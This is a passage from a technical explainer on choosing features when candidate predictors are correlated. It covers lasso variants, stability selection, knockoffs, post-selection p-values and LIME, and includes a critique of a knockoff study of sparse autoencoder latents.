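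A reader then has to interpret the cluster's name. "Message length" is a fair name for word count and character count, and the manager loses little by not seeing them separately. Selecting a cluster means that something its members share helps predict the score, but every member need not matter. A name like "refund language" could therefore lead the manager to expect the classifier to respond to "money back" as well. Some clusters have no sensible name, such as one that combines number of links with time of arrival because emails with many links tend to arrive at night. Printing the members beside the name at least lets readers judge whether it fits.

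### Adaptive lasso

The adaptive lasso keeps the original features and charges some of them more than others. Zou, in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (2006), starts with a first fit, such as ordinary least squares, and calls its coefficients b. The second fit minimises

(1/2n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σ wⱼ|βⱼ|, with wⱼ = 1/|bⱼ|^γ

where γ is a positive number, often 1. A feature with a large first coefficient pays a small penalty, and a feature with a coefficient near zero pays a large one. Ordinary lasso software can solve this if the analyst divides each column by its weight first, then divides the resulting coefficients by the same weights.

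The adaptive lasso's weights relax the irrepresentable condition. In Zhao and Yu's example with true coefficients of 2, 3 and 0, the irrelevant x₃ had a signed overlap of 2/3 + 2/3, which is above the limit of 1. With 1,000 observations, least squares gives coefficients close to 2 and 3 for the relevant features and typically about 0.1 for x₃, so the weights are about 1/2, 1/3 and 10. The condition now requires the weighted overlap, (2/3)(1/2) + (2/3)(1/3) ≈ 0.56, to be below x₃'s weight of about 10, so the adaptive lasso can easily leave x₃ out.

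As the sample grows, the penalty weights of relevant features converge to finite values, while those of irrelevant features increase without limit. Zou proved that, with a suitable λ, the chance of selecting exactly the right set approaches 1, and the coefficients become as accurate as if the analyst had known the relevant features. This result assumes a linear model, candidates that are not linearly dependent, and a first fit that converges to the true coefficients.

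Correlation makes the adaptive lasso's first fit unreliable in ordinary samples. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.95 and are equally good predictors, but in a sample of 100 their correlations with the target happen to be 0.785 and 0.765, a difference of only one standard error. Least squares gives them coefficients of 0.60 and 0.20, so the adaptive lasso penalizes x₂ three times as heavily as x₁. It drops x₂ at any λ above about 0.006, whereas the ordinary lasso would keep both features even at λ = 0.3.

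Zou showed that Breiman's non-negative garotte is the adaptive lasso with γ = 1 and the added constraint that no coefficient may change sign. Tibshirani's worry about the garotte's starting coefficients therefore also applies to the adaptive lasso.

When candidates outnumber observations, least squares has no unique solution, and some analysts use the lasso for the first fit instead. Any feature that it drops by chance then has an enormous weight and almost no prospect of returning. Nouraie and colleagues tested this version in *A Stable Lasso*, with 100 observations, 1,000 candidates and correlations of 0.8 to 0.99 within groups. They ran each method on 100 random subsamples and measured stability on a scale where 1 means identical lists and values near 0 mean no more overlap than lists chosen at random. The adaptive lasso was the most stable method in that comparison, but its F1 score was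 poor. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of selected features that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant features selected.)

Their own proposal, the Stable Lasso, instead ranks all the candidates with a ridge-type regression and gives the feature ranked r a penalty weight of 1 − 1/r. The top feature has no penalty, the second has half the normal penalty, and the tenth has 90 per cent of it. In the same simulation, the Stable Lasso's median stability was 0.75, and its F1 was higher than the ordinary lasso's at every cut-off tested. On data from 60 mice and 22,575 genes, its highest stability was 0.85, compared with 0.054 for the lasso.

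These scores overstate the method's stability, because the researchers calculated the weights once from the full data and reused them in every subsample. They note that any fixed set of unequal weights makes the subsamples agree more. One of the two mouse genes on the final list appeared in every subsample, but the gene that ranks first is guaranteed to do so because its weight is zero. An auditor with a new month of emails would have to calculate new weights, and the scores don't measure how much the weights would change.

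### Decorrelating the candidates

Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025), in *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, change the data rather than the lasso. They rank the candidates with the same kind of ridge-type regression, then apply the Gram–Schmidt process, which works down the ranking and removes from each feature whatever the features above it can predict. They rescale the remainders, which are uncorrelated with each other, to a common size and run the lasso on them. If the lasso selects a remainder, they count the original feature as selected.

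In the two-feature example, suppose x₁ ranks first. Then x₁ stays unchanged, and x₂ becomes x₂ − 0.95x₁, rescaled. This remainder's correlation with the target is (0.75 − 0.95 × 0.80)/0.312, or about −0.03. Its magnitude is below λ = 0.3, so the lasso drops it. If x₂ ranks first instead, the remainder of x₁ has a correlation of 0.28 with the target, which is also below λ. In both cases the lasso selects only the feature ranked first, so the ranking determines the selection before the lasso runs.

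The researchers proved that the transformed data satisfy the irrepresentable condition if the original columns are linearly independent and every relevant feature ranks above the irrelevant ones it is correlated with. Making the second assumption is close to assuming the answer, because the hard part of the problem is telling a relevant feature from the irrelevant ones correlated with it.

The first assumption fails whenever candidates outnumber observations. The main simulation had 500 candidates but only 50 observations, which allow at most 49 mutually uncorrelated standardised columns. Features after about the fiftieth therefore contain only rounding error. This probably explains why skipping the ranking step improved stability but gave an F1 of zero at every cut-off. The five relevant features were in positions 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, where the lasso could not find them.

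With the ranking, the method did better than the ordinary lasso on stability and F1 in most settings tested. Stability rose from about 0.2 to 0.75 on the riboflavin data, and from about 0.15 to 0.63 on a data set with 120 rats and 3,083 gene probes. As with the Stable Lasso, every subsample used the same ranking, which was based on all the data, including the target, so fresh samples might well give less agreement.

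The transformed variables only partly keep their old meaning. The top-ranked feature is unchanged, but if word count ranks first, the column still labelled "character count" now measures how many more characters an email has than its word count predicts. That is closer to average word length, or to the presence of long web links. It could be useful, but a manager would misunderstand it from the label. Features further down are harder to describe because each is what remains after accounting for all the features ranked above it. Nouraie and colleagues chose Gram–Schmidt because each new column still belongs to one original feature, whereas principal component analysis would mix all the features in every column. They advise against decorrelation when the goal is to learn how the variables depend on each other.

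*Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* describes a transformation that preserves more of the meaning. It assumes that a few hidden factors cause most of the correlation:

xⱼ = (loadings of xⱼ × common factors) + uⱼ

Here uⱼ is the part of feature j that the factors don't explain. The method estimates the factors with principal component analysis, removes their effect from both the candidates and the target, and runs the lasso on the remainders. In a linear model, the true coefficient of uⱼ equals that of xⱼ, because separating out the factors only moves their contribution into extra terms. The coefficients therefore still refer to the original features, and no ranking is necessary.

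This suits a table where one factor, such as the length of an email, affects dozens of measurements. It does little for an isolated pair like "refund" and "money back", whose overlap does not come from a factor that many candidates share. It also leaves the lasso less variance to use. If one factor gives every pair of candidates a correlation of 0.95, only 5 per cent of each candidate's variance remains.

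### Accept-Reject Lasso

The Accept-Reject Lasso builds on Liu and Zhang's distinction between true and false redundancy. It aims to keep one feature from each truly redundant group and all the relevant features from each falsely redundant one. The procedure is:

1. Run the lasso on all the data.
2. Link every pair of candidates with a correlation above 0.8 in absolute value, and treat each connected set as a problem group.
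3. Use the features in some of these groups to divide the observations into clusters, typically 10 to 30 of them.
4. Run the lasso separately on each cluster of observations.
5. If the lasso selects two or more members of a problem group together in enough clusters, add them to the original list.

Despite its name, the method never removes a feature that the first lasso selected. The main simulation had 1,000 observations and 1,000 candidates. There were 100 independent relevant features, ten groups of ten true substitutes, ten groups of ten relevant features correlated only through shifts in their averages, and 700 irrelevant features. The scoring counted one feature from each group of substitutes as correct and any others as errors, so a perfect list had 210 features. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, the results were:

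| Method | Features selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 96 | 58% | 26% | 0.35 |
| Adaptive lasso | 205 | 35% | 33% | 0.33 |
| Elastic net | 959 | 21% | 98% | 0.35 |
| Accept-Reject Lasso | 227 | 48% | 52% | 0.50 |

In a simulation, the Accept-Reject Lasso found twice as many of the right features as the lasso, but about half of the features it selected were still wrong. The simulation was also built around the distinction the method is designed to detect. On real house prices from Ames, Iowa, the method added five features to the lasso's 54 and reduced the prediction error from 0.3575 to 0.3571 standard deviations, which is very weak evidence that the five mattered.

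Liu and Zhang prove that a threshold can separate the two types of group when there are enough clusters. But the proof assumes that the lasso is more likely to select members of a group together when they are not true substitutes, and this is the assumption that most needs support. The method also needs enough data to divide into 10 or more parts, and the user has to choose the number of parts and three thresholds. It is better suited to recovering omitted features in a long list than to choosing five features.

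### Random subsets of features

If two near-duplicates, such as word count and character count, are always in the same regression, each hides the other's contribution. Liu and Zheng's method, LAMPS, avoids this by training many small models, each on a random 40 per cent of the observations and about 12 per cent of the candidates. About 88 per cent of the models that include word count leave out character count, so the method can detect that each one predicts the target.

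To measure a feature's importance, LAMPS compares the average prediction of all the models with the average of those that didn't include the feature. It tests each prediction only on observations that the models behind it weren't trained on. The feature is important if leaving it out increases the error. LAMPS then samples important features more often in the next round, up to a maximum probability of 0.8. After at most five rounds in the published experiments, it selects the features whose sampling probability is above 0.4. The small models don't have to be linear or select features themselves, so LAMPS can also find features that matter only in combination.

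Liu and Zheng tested LAMPS on linear data with 200 observations, 500 candidate features and ten relevant features, running each setting only ten times. When the relevant features were correlated mainly with each other, LAMPS had a higher F1 score than the lasso, the elastic net and the other methods in the comparison. When relevant and irrelevant features were correlated, every method did worse, and LAMPS was among the best.

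The main theory covers independent features. For correlated ones, Liu and Zheng analysed a single relevant feature with one irrelevant partner. An idealised version of LAMPS finds the relevant feature even if the two are perfectly correlated, but it excludes the partner only if the correlation isn't too high. In a simulation using decision trees, the partner dropped out at correlations up to 0.7. "Money back", whose correlation with "refund" is 0.75, might therefore stay on the list.

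On the riboflavin data, LAMPS selected three genes: YOAB, YXLD and YXLE. The last two have a correlation of 0.978, and cells transcribe them together, so a biologist may well want both. The decorrelation method had selected YXLD and LYSC from the same 71 samples. Earlier studies support genes on each list, but only YXLD is on both. Nobody knows the right answer for these data, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is better. Even with more stable methods, the selected genes still depend on which method the analyst chooses.

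### Choosing a remedy

For the auditor's list of five, clustering first is probably the best default. The grouping step doesn't use the urgency scores, readers can see what each group contains, and swaps between near-duplicates in the same group no longer change the list. If the auditor needs to know which phrase in a group the classifier responds to, a cluster average can't show that, and a method that picks one phrase may be picking it by chance.

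| Method | What it assumes | What it returns | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | Correlated features should have similar coefficients | Original features, often whole groups | Short lists and some ability to exclude redundant features |
| Group lasso | The analyst knows the groups | Whole groups | Selection within a group |
| Clustering first | Correlated features can share one description | Clusters, or one representative of each | Distinctions between members |
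| Adaptive lasso | The first fit is roughly right | A subset of the original features | Protection against chance differences in the first fit |
| Stable Lasso | The ranking puts relevant features above their correlated neighbours | A subset of the original features | Equal treatment of candidates |
| Gram–Schmidt decorrelation | The same, and no linear dependence among candidates | Remainders labelled with the original names | The original meaning of lower-ranked features |
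| Factor adjustment | A few shared factors cause most of the correlation | Original features, judged by their unshared parts | Much of the signal when the factors dominate |
| Accept-Reject Lasso | Misleading correlations weaken within clusters of observations | The lasso's list plus recovered features | Short lists, and use on small samples |
| Random feature subsets | The small models predict well on average | Original features, sometimes both of a correlated pair | Reliable exclusion of close proxies, and the speed of a single fit |

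## How can false selections be detected or limited?

The list of features selected by the lasso doesn't show how many were selected by chance. The auditor could estimate this by rerunning the lasso on random subsets of the data and checking which features are selected repeatedly, which is the idea behind stability selection. The auditor could also add artificial features known to be useless and count how many the lasso selects, as knockoff methods do.

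### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010) introduced stability selection as an addition to existing selection methods. With the lasso, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random half of the observations.
2. Run the lasso on that half over a range of λ values, and record which features it selects at each one.
3. Repeat this for about 100 random halves.
4. For each feature and each λ, calculate the share of halves in which the lasso selected the feature.
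5. Keep every feature whose highest share, over all the λ values, reaches a threshold π, typically between 0.6 and 0.9.

The analyst can set the range of λ by stopping each path once q features have entered. If V is the number of irrelevant features that the method keeps, its expected value then has an upper bound:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

If the auditor takes the first 15 of 300 candidates from each half and sets π at 0.9, the bound is 225/(0.8 × 300), or about 0.94 false selections. An irrelevant feature has at most a 15/300, or 5 per cent, chance of selection in any one half. If the auditor splits the emails into two halves that don't overlap, the chance that the lasso selects the feature in both is at most 0.05², or 0.25 per cent. A feature that appears in 90 per cent of all halves must appear in both halves of at least 80 per cent of such splits. The chance of that is at most 0.0025/0.8,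 or about 0.3 per cent, which gives the bound of 0.94 when multiplied by 300 features. Taking only the first five features from each half lowers the bound to 0.10.

The 5 per cent figure assumes that every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be selected and that the lasso picks relevant features at least as well as random guessing would. Correlation can violate both assumptions. In the earlier example with deadlines and refunds, word count had no effect of its own but entered the path first. With many emails, it would enter first in nearly every half-sample, so stability selection would keep it.

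Rajen Shah and Richard Samworth proposed drawing the halves in non-overlapping pairs. For this version, *Variable selection with error control* (2011) gives a bound on the number of kept features that have a low chance of selection in a single run. If that chance is at most 5 per cent and π = 0.9, stability selection keeps on average no more than a sixteenth as many of these features as one lasso run on half the data. This result doesn't require anyone to define which features are relevant, which suits neural networks, where few true coefficients are exactly zero. The bound doesn't cover word count, whose chance of selection is near 100 per cent.

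Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried stability selection on riboflavin data with 115 samples and 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which broke any link between the shuffled genes and the production rate. The lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly from the rest. In tests on two biological data sets with artificial targets, the number of false selections stayed close to the level they had aimed for, even though the equal-chance assumption probably failed there.

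Other statisticians' comments, printed with Meinshausen and Bühlmann's paper, were more mixed. Ismaïl Ahmed and Sylvia Richardson ran an ordinary regression on only the six unshuffled genes, and three had p-values below 0.10. The other three may have stood out only because they were correlated with the first three. Richardson also simulated data in which some relevant features were strongly correlated with irrelevant ones. Stability selection found most of the relevant features only when it also selected many irrelevant ones.

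Stability selection can discard relevant features along with irrelevant ones. Hui Zou tested it on 200 observations of 4,000 candidate features, ten of them relevant. A simple screening rule kept the 56 candidates most correlated with the target, which included 9.7 of the ten relevant features on average. Adding stability selection with a threshold of 0.9 removed almost all the irrelevant features but left only 3.2 relevant ones. Predictions can still be almost as accurate with far fewer features. When John Shawe-Taylor and Shiliang Sun predicted cholesterol levels, a lasso restricted to about 18 stable features had an error of 0.710, compared with 0.707 for an ordinary lasso that used 109.

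Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proposed a randomised lasso, which gives each feature a random penalty weight in each run. In Zhao and Yu's example, two features affect the target, and x₃ has no effect but a signed overlap of 4/3. If every feature has an even chance of a normal penalty or one 2.5 times as large, the lasso can leave x₃ out only when x₃ has the large penalty and at least one of the others has the normal one, which happens in three runs out of eight. With a large sample and a small λ, it selects x₃ in about 62 per cent of runs and the relevant features in all of them, so a threshold of 0.9 gives the right set. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the randomised lasso can succeed more generally when the irrepresentable condition fails, provided the relevant effects are large enough. Nouraie and colleagues object that the random weights may add variability.

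### Vote splitting

J. T. Kent, another commenter, pointed out that if two variables have similar explanatory power, each will tend to appear in about half of the runs. Neither reaches the threshold, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that neither is needed. The auditor's list might leave out email length because the table has two columns for it.

Faletto and Bien proved that, in the setting of their equal-probability theorem, the expected share of halves of the data on which the lasso selects a given proxy tends to 1/2 as the sample grows, while the share for x₃, which matters less, tends to 1. With ten equally good proxies and a lasso that picks one each time, each proxy would be selected on about a tenth of the halves.

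Within one data set, the split is usually uneven. Suppose the lasso always keeps exactly one of two equally good proxies. One of them will have a small accidental lead in the full data, which tends to carry over to the random halves. In a large sample, the lead in a random half is roughly the lead in the full data plus independent noise of the same typical size. The share of halves in which the lasso keeps the first proxy is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In about one data set in five, one of the proxies will therefore reach a share of 0.9, and the auditor would report it as a stable finding even though a new month of emails could easily favour the other.

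Paul Kirk, Alexandra Lewin and Michael Stumpf tested stability selection in simulations with 500 candidate features and 50 observations. Two of the eight relevant features had a correlation of 0.8 with each other. In some simulated data sets stability selection reliably chose the first of the pair, in some it chose the second, and in others it chose each in a middling share of the subsamples.

The randomised lasso can make vote splitting worse. Suppose two equally good proxies have a correlation of 0.95. With the penalty weights used above, each proxy would drop out whenever it had the large penalty and the other didn't, except at very small λ. That happens to each proxy in a quarter of runs, so neither could pass a threshold of 0.9, however many emails the auditor collected.

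In their reply, Meinshausen and Bühlmann accepted that stability selection can miss important variables that are highly correlated with others. They had designed it mainly to avoid false selections.

### Pooling votes by cluster

Kirk, Lewin and Stumpf suggested counting how often the lasso selects any member of a correlated group. Faletto and Bien developed this into cluster stability selection. The lasso still runs on the original features in each half-sample, but the method calculates, for each cluster, the share of runs in which the lasso selected at least one member. If the lasso picks word count in half of the runs and character count in the other half, their cluster gets a share of 100 per cent.

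The analyst can then represent a selected cluster by its most frequently selected member, by the simple average of its members, or by an average that gives more weight to members the lasso selected more often.

In Faletto and Bien's simulation with ten proxies for a hidden variable, plain stability selection predicted worse than the lasso at most list lengths because it left out the proxies. Cluster stability selection predicted better than both, even when one member represented each cluster. Averaging each cluster's members worked better still, partly because an average of ten noisy measurements counted as one feature. In another simulation, where five proxies had a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden variable and ten had a correlation of 0.5, the weighted average predicted best. Both simulations used the true clusters, which an auditor wouldn't have.

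Faletto and Bien also tried the method with estimated clusters, predicting the flowering time of 1,058 plants from 1,000 genetic variants. They used about 40 per cent of the plants to select variants, another 40 per cent to fit the coefficients, and the rest to measure the error. The weighted average gave the best predictions. Predictions were best at list lengths of roughly 20 to 35, where the two averaging versions were also the most stable.

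The bound on low-probability selections also applies to clusters, but it can't be used to identify which member of a cluster matters. Pooling also favours large clusters whose features are only loosely correlated. If a cluster contains 30 useless features and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of selection, the lasso selects at least one of them 79 per cent of the time. The problem is smaller when the features are closely correlated, because near-duplicates rarely have independent chances of selection.

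### Measuring agreement between lists

The simplest measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear on either. Two lists of five features that share three have an index of 3/7, or 0.43. But long lists get a high index by chance. Two random lists of 960 features from 1,000 candidates would share about 922, for an index of 0.92.

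Kuncheva's index corrects for this. For two lists of k features from p candidates, it is

(number shared − k²/p) / (k − k²/p)

Random lists score zero on average, and the two lists of five from 300 candidates score 0.59. Nogueira and colleagues extended the index to lists of different lengths. Nouraie and colleagues used this extended index to measure stability, as did Faletto and Bien.

These indices penalize swapping word count for character count as much as swapping word count for the hour of sending. They also ignore how much each feature contributes to the predictions. *An Importance Weighted Feature Selection Stability Measure* (Hamer and Dupont, 2021) gives an example in which lists of 20 features scored 0.72 on Nogueira's index, but the 15 features selected most often accounted for only about a quarter of the total importance in the models. Weighting each feature by its importance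 lowered the score to 0.21.

High agreement doesn't show that the selected features are relevant. As Hamer and Dupont note, an algorithm that always returned the same arbitrary list would be perfectly stable. In Faletto and Bien's simulation, plain stability selection was the most stable method at most list lengths because it consistently left out the proxies, which were the best predictors available. Resampling can reveal mistakes that vary from sample to sample, but a mistake caused by correlations in the whole population recurs in every sample, as in the earlier example where capital letters stood in for anger.

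### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, developed a method that limits the false discovery rate directly:

1. Build a decoy, or knockoff, for each feature without using the target. The decoys have the same correlations with each other as the originals do. Each decoy also has the same correlation with every other original feature as its own original has.
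2. Run the lasso on the originals and decoys together (600 columns for the auditor), and record the λ at which each one first enters the path.
3. Give each feature a score W. Its size is the larger of the λ values for the feature and its decoy. It is positive if the original entered first and negative if the decoy did.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most the target rate. Keep the features with W ≥ t.

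An irrelevant feature and its decoy are equally likely to enter first, so the number of decoys that win by at least t estimates how many irrelevant originals win by at least t. If 40 originals and 3 decoys pass this threshold, the estimated share of false selections is (1 + 3)/40, or 10 per cent. Barber and Candès proved that the false discovery rate stays at or below the chosen level for any effect sizes and any correlations, provided no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. The proof assumes that the target is a weighted sum of the candidates plus normal noise, and that there are more observations than candidates.

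Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of 10 per cent requires at least ten originals to pass the threshold, even if no decoy does. The method therefore returns ten or more features, or none. An auditor who wants exactly five features would have to accept a target of at least 20 per cent.

A false discovery here is a selected feature whose coefficient is zero in the linear model with all the candidates, which means it has no association with the target once the other 299 are known. "Money back" had a correlation of 0.6 with the urgency score, but selecting it would be a false discovery because "refund" is also in the table. Selecting word count would also be a false discovery in the example with deadlines and refunds. Its decoy has the same correlations with the two causes, so the decoy enters before word count in half of all samples. Word count might still get onto a long list in the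 other half, because the method limits the average share of false features on the list, not the chance of selecting each one.

*Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced model-X knockoffs, which test whether a feature and the target are independent given all the other candidate features. The method works without a linear model for the target, but it requires the distribution of the features to be known.

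Suppose the auditor's table contains word count twice. Once one copy is known, the other has no remaining association with the score, so both fail the test even if length is the strongest influence on the classifier. The decoys also fail, because a decoy of the first copy must have the same correlation with the second copy as the first copy does, which is 1. The decoy is therefore identical to the original, so W is zero, and the method never selects a feature whose W is zero.

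Near-duplicates can pass, but the test has much less power to detect them. The simplest construction gives every decoy the same correlation with its original, 1 − s, where s is twice the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, capped at 1. For two features with correlation ρ, the smallest eigenvalue is 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.95, s is 0.1 and each decoy has a correlation of 0.9 with its original. The original's lead over its decoy, measured by their correlations with the target, is s times the original's true coefficient, so it is a tenth as large as with an uncorrelated decoy. The noise in the lead shrinks only in proportion to √s, so the auditor would need about ten times as many emails to tell the two apart equally reliably.

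With one s for the whole table, a single pair of near-duplicates weakens the test for all 300 features. The auditor can confine the loss of power to that pair by choosing s separately for each feature. Some loss is unavoidable, because ordinary regression also needs about ten times as much data to estimate the separate coefficients of two features with a correlation of 0.95 as it does for two uncorrelated features.

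The decoys can make real effects even harder to detect. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) reports a simulation that compared 100 treatment groups with the same control group, which made the comparisons correlated. Thirty treatments had real effects, large enough for a standard procedure to detect about 30 per cent of them. Barber and Candès's knockoffs detected almost none, at false discovery rate targets of both 5 and 20 per cent, because the decoys added so much noise. For a table like the auditor's, it would make sense to cluster the features first and build decoys for the cluster representatives. The procedure would then test whether length matters once the other clusters are known.

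### A test of sparse autoencoder latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied model-X knockoffs to a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through the model and kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation. A logistic regression with a lasso penalty then predicted whether each sentence was positive or negative. At a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent, the knockoff method selected 129 of the 512 latents. Enkhbayar concluded that about 25 per cent of the latents carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

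The claim about the 75 per cent doesn't follow, because a latent can also fail the test when other latents carry the same information or when its effect is too small to detect. The reported scores suggest that some relevant latents did fail. The original scored higher than its decoy for 332 of the 512 latents. If irrelevant latents score above and below their decoys equally often, at most about 180 of those 332 are irrelevant, because only 180 latents didn't score higher. That leaves roughly 150 or more relevant latents, but only about 116 of the 129 selected latents are relevant after subtracting about 13 expected false discoveries.

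The claim about the selected 25 per cent depends on the decoys. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the latents' means and covariances, but real latents aren't normally distributed. One of the three highest-scoring latents was zero on 95 per cent of the sentences, whereas a normally distributed decoy is almost never exactly zero and can be negative. Originals and decoys therefore differ in ways unrelated to the target, so the argument that an irrelevant latent is as likely as not to outscore its decoy no longer strictly applies. Enkhbayar mentions the Gaussian approximation in the abstract but says in the introduction that the method doesn't assume normality. The effect of the mismatch is unclear, but Enkhbayar could have checked it by generating artificial labels from a few known latents and counting the false discoveries.

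The decoys are also random, and Enkhbayar used only one seed. Another seed would give different scores and probably a somewhat different list. Repeating the procedure with 20 seeds would show which of the 129 latents are selected only with some seeds. The 10 per cent target applies to the average share of false selections over such repetitions and over new data, so it doesn't justify Enkhbayar's statement that at most 10 per cent of these particular 129 are false.

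Enkhbayar also reports that the selected latents' average score was 5.4 times the average absolute score of the others. Selecting latents by score guarantees a gap. Even if all the scores were normally distributed noise, the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2.

The latents were selected for their association with the sentiment label in the data, not with the model's output, which is the most important limit on what the list explains. A selected latent may carry information about sentiment that the other 511 lack, but Pythia-70M might not use it when predicting the next word. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association doesn't imply causal importance and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

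### P-values after selection

Many analysts refit the lasso's selected features by ordinary least squares and report the resulting p-values. Those p-values are valid only if the analyst chose the features without looking at the data. Among 300 independent candidates unrelated to the target, the one most correlated with it in the sample typically has a p-value of about 0.002, so a low p-value for a selected feature is weak evidence that the feature is related to the target.

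Suppose the auditor has 100 emails and one candidate feature with no real effect, and sets λ at 0.2. The sample correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so the lasso selects the feature only if the correlation is more than two standard errors from zero. If the correlation is 0.21, the ordinary p-value is 0.036. But among chance correlations large enough to lead to selection, 78 per cent are at least 0.21 in size.

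Selective inference gives the p-value of 0.78 because it calculates each p-value from only those possible data sets in which the lasso would have made the same selection. A correlation of 0.35 would still give a p-value of 0.01. The method also works with many candidate features. For a fixed λ, the lasso's optimality conditions imply that it selects a particular list of features with particular signs exactly when the target values satisfy a set of linear inequalities. If the noise is normal, each refitted coefficient then follows a truncated normal distribution whose cutoffs software can calculate. The calculation has to change if the auditor used the same data to choose λ, and confidence intervals can be very wide for features that were barely selected.

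Data splitting is simpler. The auditor selects features with 2,500 emails and calculates p-values with the other 2,500. Because the second set wasn't used for selection, ordinary p-values are valid again, though they still need the usual correction for testing several features. However, each step uses only half the data, and a different split may select different features.

Either way, the p-values usually test whether a feature matters given the other features on the list, while knockoffs test whether it matters given all 300 candidates. If the lasso selected "money back" and missed "refund", "money back" would probably pass easily, because nothing else on the list would account for its correlation with the score.

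## Does perturbing the input at random remove the correlation?

The auditor's table describes emails that customers wrote, but the auditor can also run the classifier on altered copies of them. Starting from one email that contains both "refund" and "money back", the auditor tosses a coin for each phrase, deletes the phrase if the coin lands tails, and records the new urgency score. Over many copies, "refund" is present half the time whether or not "money back" is. This removes the correlation of 0.75 between the two phrases, so if the classifier responds only to "refund", only "refund" will predict the score.

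Each copy corresponds to a mask, a row of 1s and 0s showing which parts the auditor kept. Across n masks, the correlation between any two candidates is zero on average, with a standard error of 1/√n. This suits the lasso, whose worst failures come from correlated candidates. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this as the reason that 32 masks were enough for a document of 98 sentences. Wainwright's formula, which strictly applies to normally distributed features, gives about 21 as the number of observations needed when two of 98 candidates matter. Some correlations still arise by chance, and with 32 masks the largest of the 4,753 correlations between pairs of sentences is typically around 0.6.

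Random perturbation can only separate the effects of features that the auditor can change separately. Deleting words from an email lowers its word count and its character count together, so no set of deletions will make the two independent. If the model's input is a table of numbers, the auditor can set each column freely, but this creates impossible cases, such as an email with 900 words and 300 characters.

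### How LIME works

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, made this approach popular. Its name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It explains one prediction at a time and needs only the ability to run the model. For a table of numbers, the default version works as follows:

1. Perturb. The software divides each feature's range into four bins with equal numbers of training cases. For each artificial case, it picks a bin at random for every feature separately, then draws a value from that bin. The candidate is 1 if the value is in the same bin as in the real case, and 0 otherwise.
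2. Query. It runs the model on every artificial case and records the outputs.
3. Weight by closeness. A case in which m features have changed bins gets a weight of exp(−m/2ν²), where the bandwidth ν sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Select. It runs a weighted lasso and follows the path until k features have entered.
5. Refit. It fits the k features again by weighted least squares or ridge regression, and reports their coefficients.

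Weighting the cases doesn't bring the correlation back. Each case's weight is a product with one factor per feature, so the candidates stay independent. The artificial cases are only loosely "local", though, because each feature stays in its original bin a quarter of the time. With 30 features, a typical artificial case differs from the real one in 22 or 23 features.

Having many features makes this worse. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) explain that as the number of features grows, the distances from the real case to the artificial ones become nearly equal, so the weights no longer separate near cases from far ones. When they applied LIME to a credit-scoring model with 100 variables, it gave almost all of them small, similar importance. They cut the variables to 20 before going further.

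With enough artificial cases, LIME gives sensible answers for simple models. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the values that the coefficients approach as the number of cases grows, for the default version without its selection step. If the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own. If the model doesn't use a feature, that feature's coefficient is zero apart from sampling noise. A regression on collected data doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier mortality example, a lasso on real patients could select body mass index even though the model didn't use it. LIME varies body mass index independently of the other features, so the coefficient for body mass index would be close to zero.

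The same theory shows where LIME goes wrong. For models built from decision trees, it can produce misleading artefacts. For some bandwidths, the coefficient of a feature that the model uses cancels to zero. The explanation also depends only on which bins the real case falls in, so a tiny change in one value has no effect unless it crosses a bin boundary, when the explanation can change completely.

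### Why the lists still vary

LIME draws new artificial cases every time it runs, so two runs on the same model and the same case can give different lists. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest of 500 decision trees to tell malignant from benign breast tumours, using 30 measurements. They then ran LIME 100 times on one test case, generating 1,000 artificial cases and listing five features each time. Only three features were on the list consistently, though their order changed, and the remaining places varied considerably.

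In a further 20 runs, the variation was uneven across ranks. The same two features always took the first two places, and the average agreement on first place was 0.61, which corresponds to one of them leading in 15 runs and the other in 5. The third feature never changed. For the top four, the average Jaccard index was 0.66. Since the same three features always made up the top three, this means that two runs agreed on the fourth feature only about 15 per cent of the time, and that at least five different features took fourth place.

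Correlation between the candidates can't be the cause here, because the artificial cases have almost none. The lasso has trouble because several features have similar effects, and sampling noise decides which looks strongest. Zhou and colleagues reproduced the problem with a target that had no noise at all:

y = x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃

The three features were independent and normally distributed. With 1,000 observations, x₃ entered the path before x₂ in about 20 per cent of runs. This is the shrinkage noise that Su and colleagues identified. Most of the effect of x₁ is still in the residual, so small chance correlations with x₁ can outweigh the difference between 0.75 and 0.7.

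The breast cancer measurements include the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei, and these three are nearly interchangeable in real patients. A random forest trained on them probably splits on all three, so each has a modest effect. If so, correlation in the training data still matters because it shaped the model, and perturbing the input cannot undo that.

The remedy in *S-LIME* is to keep adding artificial cases until the order is clear. At each step of the path, the method compares the two candidates with the highest residual correlations, ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, and accepts the leader only if

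ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > z√(2s²/n)

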